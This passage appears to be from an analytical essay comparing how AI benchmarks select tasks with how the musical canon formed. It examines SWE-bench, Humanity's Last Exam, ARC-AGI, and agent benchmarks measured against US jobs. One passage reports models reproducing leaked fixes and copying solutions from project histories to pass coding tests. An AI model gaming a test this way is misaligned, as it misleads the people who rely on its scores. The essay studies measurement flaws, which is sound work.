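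One of the review's examples is AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that does well on it may still fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

Designers also copy from one another, much as the compilers of composer dictionaries did. In the same review, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, along with any bias in that data. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers benchmarks from research papers up to 2024, which may not be the ones companies favor now.

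### Answers that are easy to check

A benchmark needs a way to score answers, and paying people to grade thousands of them is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks at least partly used exact matching, in which a computer compares the model's answer with a stored one. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Printing also affected which music survived. The lament from *L'Arianna* was printed and survives, but the rest of the opera's music is lost. Printers needed only music that would sell, whereas exact matching needs tasks with a right answer. That excludes many tasks, such as writing a eulogy or deciding which of two job candidates to hire.

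Ease of checking also affects how good models become at a task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. In such fields, developers can train a model on a huge number of problems and reward the right answers. Ease of checking therefore both helps a task get into a benchmark and makes it easier to train for, which makes the covariance in the selection formula positive and pushes scores above the true average.

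A clear scoring rule can also hide an unclear purpose. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is hard to judge if nobody has defined that ability. In the review, 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that experts broadly accept.

Researchers can't reasonably wait for agreement about what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means before they try to measure it, so a contested definition isn't always the designer's fault. But designers can at least state which meaning their test uses, and more than a fifth didn't.

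### How 93,139 code changes became 500 tasks

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software. It is now mainly of historical interest, but its designers, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), published how many tasks were left after each filter. They took their material from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People who find a bug or want a new feature open an "issue" describing it. A programmer can then submit a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

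Jimenez and colleagues collected pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have better tests. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, which suggested that the programmer had written a test for the fix. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded the task if the software failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing.

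| Step | Changes left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | |
| Merged, resolved an issue and altered the tests | 11,407 | 12% |
| Ran properly, with at least one test going from fail to pass | 2,294 | 20% |

For each of the 2,294 tasks, a model receives the issue and the code from before the fix. It writes its own change, and a computer runs the tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

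Each filter had a sensible purpose, but each also favored some kinds of tasks over others. Requiring a merged fix leaves out every bug that nobody managed to fix, which is survivorship bias in the strict sense. The filters also changed the mix of projects. Django, a tool for building websites, supplied 18% of the original changes but 37% of the final tasks. Matplotlib, which draws charts, supplied the same share of the changes but only 8% of the tasks, perhaps because it's harder to write an automatic test for how a chart looks.

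In 2024 OpenAI filtered the SWE-bench tasks again. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers examined a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three of them looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample, mostly because the tests could fail a correct solution or the issue didn't make clear what to do. OpenAI then chose 500 of the roughly 540 tasks that remained.

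GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. Success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks accounts for at least part of the increase. But the mix of tasks also became easier. The reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, compared with only 45 of the 500 tasks (9%) in the new set, although OpenAI had kept as many of these longer tasks as it could. Longer tasks are probably harder to describe completely and test fairly, so the quality filter removed a larger share of them.

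Editors of music anthologies work under similar practical limits, but they also use their own taste and seldom publish what they rejected and why. The SWE-bench rules are explicit enough that someone else could apply them and get nearly the same tasks.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that had once been difficult. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions meant to test the frontier of human knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, with prizes of up to $5,000 for each of the best questions.

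The organizers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed. Experts then reviewed these for quality, and the organizers kept 2,500 for the public exam.

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly makes an exam harder than the field it covers. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible questions, and a model always answers 800 of them correctly and has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of the other 200 correctly. It scores 82% on the whole field. A designer asks the model each question once and throws out those it gets right, which leaves about 180. The same model would score about 10% on the resulting exam.

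Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on their exam are "partially by design." They also noticed that models used to filter the questions could still answer a few of them, which they attribute to randomness in the models' answers, as in the example. The exam is useful for comparing models near the limit of their ability, but it can't show how often a model fails at mathematics or history questions in general.

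Filtering by failure also raises the share of questions whose stored answer is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept. In the example, suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong stored answer that the model never gives. All 20 are kept, along with about 176 of the other 980, so the share of questions with wrong stored answers rises from 2% in the original set to about 10% in the exam.

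Expert review should catch many such errors, but it evidently missed some. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the stored answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam were incorrect or physically impossible. The paper selected text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the error rate in the rest of the exam could be higher or lower.

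Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading AI models had tried and failed to answer. No process in the history of the canon selected pieces because the best orchestras had tried and failed to play them. Critics and editors chose pieces that had impressed them or, less often, someone else.

### Which tests do developers report?

A new benchmark has little influence on a model's reputation until developers start to report it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) were used for only one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common in 16%.

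Developers who adopt a benchmark play a role like that of the people who chose concert programs and so turned admired music into a performing canon. But the people who chose among Palestrina, Handel and Bach weren't competing with those composers, while AI developers choose the tests by which others will judge their own products and can see the scores before deciding which to announce. At least 36 of the 231 benchmarks were partly or wholly created by a developer that used them on its own models.

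If developers leave out tests on which a new model did badly, the published scores are subject to survivorship bias. Baack and colleagues couldn't measure these omissions because they saw only what the companies announced. They excluded the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so some results missing from the announcements may be public.

Such a fragmented collection doesn't look much like a canon because it has no lasting core of widely used tests. Almost 72% of the benchmarks that developers used in 2025 were no more than about three years old. The most popular one comes from a single year's mathematics contest, so it was likely to look dated within a year. The large number of rarely used tests doesn't explain the difference, since a great many composers appeared only once at the Proms and a few famous ones still dominated the programs.

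Developers don't agree on what the popular tests measure. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence."

In Weber's terms, the collection is closer to a repertory than to a canon, though it has a small core with something like canonical authority. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report. Developers didn't abandon the exam, though its use might have grown even faster without the criticism.

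Ideology supports this core, as it supported the musical canon. The MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers present these two popular tests as ways to track progress toward AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of tasks. This goal gives people a reason to care about the scores even if the questions don't interest them.

Both tests are among the five most popular in a category that Baack and colleagues call "general knowledge application." They conclude that these five mostly cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is true of GPQA Diamond, which is all chemistry, physics and biology, and of Humanity's Last Exam, which is 41% mathematics and only 9% humanities and social science. But technical subjects make up about half of MMMU and MMLU-Pro, and a third of MMLU. The tests do favor technical subjects, but "mostly" is too strong for some of them. Technical subjects account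 for 42% of all the questions in the five tests, or a little over half if health and medicine are included, while art and design make up 3.1%.

### Why tests are dropped

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a benchmark can become obsolete once AI systems succeed at it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI." The first version, from 2019, consisted of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. It remained difficult for AI until 2024. A harder version with the same format followed in March 2025.

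ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of these testers completed every level on their first encounter.

The score for each level depends on how many moves the model needs compared with a fairly good human player. The designers square that ratio, so a model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%. They also stop a run once it has used about five times the human number, so the slowest successful run on a level earns about 4%. At launch the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Solving most of the levels slowly would have earned more, so they must have been failing nearly all of them.

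Scores on the earlier versions did not stay low. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in the first test. A new technique reached 53.5% in 2024, and leading models made rapid progress on the first two tests between late 2024 and late 2025. As scores keep rising, a benchmark eventually reaches saturation, meaning that leading models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

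The ARC Prize Foundation expected to need new versions of its benchmark because it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human abilities, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls a moving target. That gap is reasonable to measure, but when designers of any suite replace tests that models have mastered with ones they still fail, the suite comes to overrepresent what models can't do. The older abilities stop counting toward the score, even though people may use them every day.

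Musical works also go out of use, but usually because performers or audiences lose interest. A benchmark suite tends to discard tests once models succeed on them, whereas works such as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony stayed in the canon after orchestras could play them well.

Developers tend to drop a benchmark once leading models score high on it, but not always. MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, although leading models had already passed 90%. An old test lets a developer compare a new model with many earlier ones, and a high score looks good in an announcement.

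Tests also fall out of use because people find faults in them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the 500 tasks it had selected less than two years earlier. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow improvement.

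OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix could still fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this in 2023. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably much lower than 59.4%, but it must be at least 16%.

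OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. When its researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of one task, the model reproduced details of the problem and the exact fix. Leaked solutions raise scores, whereas unfair tests lower them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its rankings after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The older test, SWE-bench Verified, is still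 available, and the research group Epoch AI still lists it, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed."

### Where benchmarks differ from inherited music

A benchmark's designers choose its tasks for a purpose. They can explain their rules and, if the selection turns out badly, change it for the next version. By contrast, the surviving record of fourteenth-century song is the unplanned result of thousands of separate decisions by scribes, librarians and bookbinders, most of whom had no interest in giving later historians a fair sample.

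The tasks that benchmark builders leave out usually still exist. More than 90,000 of the code changes that Jimenez and colleagues collected never became SWE-bench tasks, and a researcher could still draw a random sample of them. Historians can't sample lost songs, and have to estimate even how many there were.

Drawing the sample would be easier than grading a model's attempts at it, though. Many of the changes dropped out because they had no suitable test, so people would have to do the grading, which is expensive. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive when discussing GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers.

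Developers also train their models with benchmarks in mind, a problem that old music doesn't have. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development as well as measure it. Even without cheating, a developer can create many problems similar to those in a popular test, have a model solve them, and train on the correct solutions.

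The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 received the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning on one of them, it correctly named the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers, such as green for 3, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC material.

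The improvement may still be real. The foundation also argues that progress on its first two tests correctly signaled the arrival of models that could reason, and that those models later became useful coding tools. Practice on puzzles may improve other abilities, just as composers who imitated Palestrina learned skills they could use in their own music.

Training models toward a benchmark changes what its questions are evidence of, whereas Palestrina's masses remained the same evidence about the sixteenth century however many composers imitated him. A question may enter a benchmark because it is harder for models than most questions of its kind. After a year of training on similar questions, it may be easier for them than most, and its bias will have reversed even though its wording is the same.

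## Which tasks do benchmark suites leave out?

Gustar could show how famous music differed from ordinary music because Pazdírek's catalog listed works regardless of merit. O*NET, a government database, can serve the same purpose for paid work in the United States. It describes what people do in 1,016 occupations, whether or not anyone has tried to automate them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Zora Wang and colleagues used it to examine benchmarks for AI agents, systems that complete a task over many steps, for example by operating a web browser.

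### 43 benchmarks and one labor market

Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They gave a language model, GPT-5, a task's instructions and a list of O*NET categories, and asked it to choose every category that applied. They used two lists. One divides work into 23 broad fields, such as management or legal work, and then into occupations and specific duties. The other has 41 skills, such as "getting information".

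To save money, they did this for a sample of 10,288 tasks. They drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added hardly any new fields or skills, which usually meant 300 tasks for large benchmarks. They tested this rule with Chao1, the formula that gives a minimum for lost songs. In repeated trials on shuffled SWE-bench tasks, sampling stopped after about 90 tasks on average and had found an estimated 80% of the benchmark's fields. The sample may therefore lack some rare kinds of task, but including them would hardly change the overall percentages.

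People checked some of the model's choices and agreed with about 90%. The paper's two accounts of this check differ. In the main text, two people judged 90 tasks, while in the appendix three graduate students judged 20 tasks from each benchmark. Both accounts give similar agreement rates, so the discrepancy matters little for results this lopsided.

Many tasks matched more than one field, so there were 19,179 matches in all. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter article about the study, lists 8,622 of these (45%) under computing and mathematics. Wang and colleagues put that field at 7.6% of US employment. They estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but management supplied only 1.4% of the matches. Architecture and engineering (an estimated 71% digital) supplied 0.7%, and legal work (an estimated 70%) supplied 0.3%.

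The coverage of skills was just as uneven. "Getting information" and "working with computers" dominated, and according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, no tasks involved guiding subordinates or developing teams. The two dominant skills make up about 5% of employment. Wang and colleagues stress how small this share is, but it is about average for two skills, because they divided employment among 41.

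Together the benchmarks cover 13 of 23 fields (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous, because one matching task seems to be enough for a field to count as covered. A large benchmark can also be narrow. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks but covers only two fields and five skills, while GDPval covers 11 fields and 24 skills with 220 tasks.

Even a task in the right field may be a poor sample of the job, because real work often requires people to combine several skills. More than a quarter of the tasks needed only one skill, and only 8.5% involved more than three fields.

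### Is convenience the reason?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" drives the choice of tasks more than employment or economic value does. Designers favor fields where they can easily write clear instructions and check results.

Management is good evidence that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to score. If they only wanted work that a computer can reach, a field that is 88% digital should supply plenty of tasks. But a manager's goals are often ambiguous, and it may take a year to find out whether a decision was right. The percentages alone can't establish designers' motives, though Bean and colleagues' finding that benchmarks often rely on convenience sampling and exact matching also suggests this preference.

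Designers may also have had better reasons to favor programming. Wang and colleagues accept that an agent that can write software can use it to do other kinds of work. The newsletter article calls software engineering "an incubator" for agents in other fields. Programming may therefore deserve a larger share of benchmark tasks than it has of jobs, though this wouldn't justify including almost no legal tasks.

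### How far can we trust the percentages?

The 7.6% figure looks wrong as a share of all employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) counts 154.2 million jobs in May 2024, of which 5.2 million, or 3.4%, were computer and mathematical jobs. Wang and colleagues may have calculated a share of digital work only. With the official figure, computing's share of the benchmark matches is 13 times its share of jobs, not six.

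| Field | Share of benchmark matches | Share of US jobs | Share of US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The management figure is also uncertain. The newsletter article counts 676 management examples, which would be 3.5% of the matches, still only half of management's share of jobs. Office and administrative support has about 17% of the matches and 12% of the jobs, so it isn't neglected.

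Counting tasks can give the largest benchmarks too much influence. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks. Sampling cut their share to 14%, so they can't explain the result. But taking about 300 tasks from every large benchmark gives an obscure one as much weight as a famous one. The study describes the benchmarks that researchers have built, which may differ from those developers use for the scores they announce, just as the music people produce differs from the music people hear.

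The label "computer and mathematical" also seems to cover much more than programming. If a task counts only once in each field, more than four-fifths of the sampled tasks matched this field, but only a quarter came from benchmarks that Wang and colleagues classify as software engineering. The model probably also gave this label to a lot of other work done on a computer. The human checkers sometimes had trouble choosing a field too. For example, they could have assigned "build a music recommendation system" to either media or computing.

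The study also left out single-step tests, such as exam questions. Wang and colleagues say these tests already cover parts of many fields that agent benchmarks neglect. Models may therefore be tested on law even if the figure for legal work is low.

Finally, the occupations and job counts are American. The most common occupation in the official US figures, which exclude the self-employed and most of agriculture, is home health and personal care aide, with 4.0 million jobs. A country with many small farms would have a very different mix of work. None of this is likely to reverse the finding that agent benchmarks overrepresent computing relative to jobs, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

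### Jobs, requests or abilities?

Employment shares are the right comparison for estimating how much paid work AI could do, but they are less suitable for measuring "general capability". People get paid only for work that is worth what they charge, so nobody has a job reading a million documents to find one sentence. An AI system that could do this would have a new and useful ability that employment shares don't measure.

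Paid work can also be weighted in several ways, such as by number of jobs or by wages. Management is 7% of US jobs but 15% of wages. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. *JobBench* instead uses the work that professionals say they want to hand over to AI, so a tedious task might matter more there than its economic value would suggest.

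A benchmark suite could instead represent what people ask AI to do. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, took the 100 most common tasks from over four million requests to Anthropic's Claude and sorted them into six kinds. Weighted by use, 65% involved technical help and 59% involved reviewing work, with many tasks counting as both. They found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because their examples of reviewing include fixing software errors, which coding benchmarks test. But those benchmarks can't show whether a model gives good advice about the tone of an email.

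Users of different products also ask for different things. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) gives the share of computing tasks on its chatbot website, Claude.ai. Vaizle's *OpenAI reveals how people use ChatGPT* gives the share of coding in ordinary ChatGPT use, from an OpenAI study. The Decoder reports an Anthropic analysis of agents' tool calls, the individual actions they take with software. The categories aren't identical, but the differences are enormous:

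| Possible target | Share that is computing or coding |
|---|---|
| US jobs, May 2024 | 3.4% |
| Consumer ChatGPT messages, 2025 | about 4% |
| US wages, May 2024 | 5.8% |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35% |
| Agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface | nearly 50% |

Computing makes up 45% of the agent benchmarks, which is far too much if they are supposed to represent American jobs, but about right if they are supposed to represent what agents do. But measuring agent use by calls can overstate programming's share of the work, because an agent splits a programming job into many small calls. People may also use agents mostly for programming because developers trained them to be good at it, so a suite that copied current use would miss the jobs that agents do badly.

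Comparing what people ask AI with what they ask each other can help show whether AI's limits have changed their questions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that people seek similar climate knowledge from AI and from other people, so those limits don't seem to have changed the questions much in that subject. But the benchmarks emphasized science and looking up facts, while users wanted broader knowledge that they could apply. The users had agreed to share their conversations and mostly wrote in English, so they may not be typical.

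People's requests also change quickly. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% within months, partly because there were more casual users. Many first-time users had arrived during a Super Bowl advertising campaign. A score weighted by requests could change because of an advertisement, though it would be strange to say that Claude's general capability had changed.

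Human cognitive abilities are a more stable target. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten, including perception, memory and reasoning. They find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of adults each system outperforms on each ability.

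The main difficulty is deciding which abilities to list and how much each should count. Burnell and colleagues admit that some human abilities may not matter for AI, and that AI may have others that people lack. Researchers can at least weight jobs by the number of workers, but they have no comparable way to decide whether attention should count more than memory. Reporting a separate result for each ability avoids part of this problem.

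*A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines ten abilities, taken from an established theory of human intelligence, into one score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and the paper found that models of the time were especially weak at storing long-term memories. A suite built from job tasks could miss this weakness if every task fits into a single session.

A law firm deciding whether to buy an AI system needs a sample of legal work, while a developer improving a chatbot needs a sample of its users' requests. A sample of abilities comes closest to what most people mean by "general", but only if results on the tests carry over to other tasks. Benchmark designers should therefore state which of these a suite is meant to represent, because a single score for "general capability" doesn't show it.

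### Can any suite stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can cover everything. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door labeled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

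Raji and colleagues criticized two benchmarks that were influential at the time, describing such collections as "samples of convenience". ImageNet tested whether programs could recognize objects in photographs, and GLUE combined a few tests of English. Many researchers treated high scores on them as progress toward general vision or language understanding. GLUE's designers had chosen its tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues, filtering out some for reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

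"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that adding pictures or tasks wouldn't turn a benchmark into a test of general ability, just as adding rooms wouldn't complete the museum of everything that Grover visits in the Sesame Street book. Every dataset comes from particular people and places, while general ability is supposed to work in any context, so a score can support a claim about a well-defined task but not about ability in general.

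A survey of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions because researchers can define the population and give its members a known chance of being chosen. A finite benchmark could be representative in the same way, but nobody has a list of everything intelligence can do, so nobody can draw a random sample from it. The objection that benchmarks are unrepresentative is therefore much stronger against a claim of general ability than against a claim about American jobs, which O*NET lists.

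Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a suite doesn't have to contain everything if its results predict performance elsewhere. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it is useful if people who pass it also drive safely on other roads. Raji and colleagues themselves give this reply some support when they credit ImageNet with making the deep learning movement possible and note that researchers first demonstrated the success of BERT, an important language model, on GLUE. In both cases, methods that did well on a narrow test proved useful far beyond it. But these cases are famous, and benchmarks that led researchers to useless methods are easier to forget.

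Benchmark scores can also become poor predictors of success on real work when developers train for the test. The hypothetical model above scores 70% on the benchmark and 40% on real work, so someone who knew this could subtract 30 points from its future benchmark scores to predict its success on real work. If training then raises its success on well-specified tasks from 80% to 90% and changes nothing else, its benchmark score rises to 78%. This method would predict 48% on real work, but the true figure would be 42%.

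A suite may also rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who said that 80% accuracy might be fine for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Burnell and colleagues are more optimistic about measuring general ability, but they still say that cognitive tests can't replace trials where people will use the system. The reply to Raji and colleagues is sound in principle, but it requires researchers to keep testing generality on tasks outside the suite.

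### When an AI test uses the musical canon

The selection of music and the selection of benchmark tasks sometimes affect the same test. *Style-based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores* (Simonetta, 2025) reviews 58 papers on programs that try to identify a composer from the notes of a score. Researchers tested their programs most often on Bach, followed by Mozart, Haydn, Beethoven and Chopin. The first four also dominate the theories of tonal music that London examined.

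Simonetta thinks the likely reason is the popularity of one collection of digital scores. The canon probably influenced whose music people digitized, and researchers then used those files because they were convenient. The effects of these two selections multiply. If fame makes a composer's music ten times as likely to be digitized, and five times as likely to be used in a test once digitized, then it makes the music fifty times as likely to end up in a test.

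The tests are also small. Half of the experiments used no more than about 250 pieces or excerpts, and they included four composers on average. Seven studies used the same 107 examples by Haydn and Mozart, and their best programs identified 79% to 89% correctly. Three other studies used a different set of 207 examples by the same two composers, and each reached 75%. A program's apparent skill may therefore depend partly on which ready-made collection its designers chose.

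Many early studies made the task easier by mixing composers from different centuries. A program can separate Bach from Chopin by recognizing the period, without learning either composer's individual style. Haydn and Mozart are harder to separate, but even a program that separates them may not have identified what is distinctive about Haydn. If it has never been trained on music by their contemporaries, it could mistake common features of the period for Haydn's own, as did the scholars whom Neuwirth corrected.

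Historians usually want help with works of doubtful authorship, and the real composer may be someone obscure. Simonetta found no studies that allowed for a composer outside the list of candidates. A program trained only on Haydn and Mozart would have to assign the opus 3 quartets to one of them, even if Hoffstetter wrote them all.

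## Do the missing tasks change the verdict on what AI can do?

The 43 agent benchmarks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* overrepresent computing and omit ten of 23 fields of work. These gaps alone don't prove that the scores are misleading. People use scores to judge how much work a model can do, which of two models is better, and how fast models are improving. Missing tasks can distort each judgment, but under different conditions.

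Leaving tasks out of a benchmark misstates how well AI models perform only if their success rates on the missing tasks differ from those on the included ones. It changes the models' ranking only if they have different strengths, because an equal error for every model leaves their order the same.

A benchmark mismeasures the rate of progress if models improve at different rates on the tasks it includes and the tasks it leaves out. Suppose that in January a model succeeds on 40% of both programming and legal tasks, and that by December its successor succeeds on 70% of the programming tasks and 50% of the legal ones. In January, a programming benchmark would have given the right level for both. Over the year, it would show a gain of 30 percentage points, while a legal benchmark would show a gain of 10.

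To find out whether any of this happens, we need scores on work that most suites leave out. Three recent benchmarks supply some.

### Three samples of professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues, who built GDPval for OpenAI, started with the nine largest sectors of the US economy. From each, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, based on work they had done. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional and decided which better met the request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which was which, since Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok.

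*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects. The researchers bought old projects from people who work through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ruled out 21 as unsuitable for a standard test. They then collected 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 categories. Three people compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share that passes.

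Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed for the widest coverage in *Agents' Last Exam*. They sorted the government's list of occupations into 55 fields of digital work and asked more than 250 professionals for projects that had taken them days or weeks. They accepted a project only if its result could be checked against something definite. Reproducing an existing game would meet this requirement because a program can compare the copy with the original, but "Design a role-playing game with monsters" would not. Programs do nearly all the grading, and a model passes a task only if it gets full credit.

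| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 | 1,490 at launch; 122 in the current public set |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Hours to weeks |
| Who grades | Experts, comparing unlabeled work | Three people acting as the client | Mostly programs |
| Top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

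The top scores date from different times. The GDPval figure, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied in April. The Remote Labor Index figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% in July. The index's leaderboard doesn't yet include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. The Agents' Last Exam figure, from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, is the most recent.

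Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has newer results for GDPval's tasks, but it compares models only with one another, using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, while the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600. The 266-point gap means Opus's work should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. Because the benchmark includes no human work, its ratings can't show how either model compares with a professional.

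### One model, three very different scores

In 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, passed 24.0% of the original public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and completed 15 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (6.25%).

Breadth of coverage can't explain these differences. Sun and colleagues matched other benchmarks to their 55 fields and found that GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, yet its score falls between theirs. Its coverage is also thin, since its 122 tasks average about two per field. The current set has 19 tasks in business and finance but two in law.

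Task length does not seem to explain the lower scores. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, models succeeded about as often on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly more often. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

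*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. It compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. APEX tasks take a person about two hours, less than a third as long as GDPval tasks. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on APEX, compared with 74% on GDPval. The designers of APEX used AI to make the tasks harder and hid the relevant files among many irrelevant ones.

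This also weakens one claim for the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues note that their projects take about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs, which makes the benchmark representative in length. But if success hardly depends on length, matching length does almost nothing to correct the score.

### How much of the difference is grading?

Strict grading can greatly lower a score. In the current version of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed 45.9% of the tasks, but its average score for the same work was 77.4% with partial credit.

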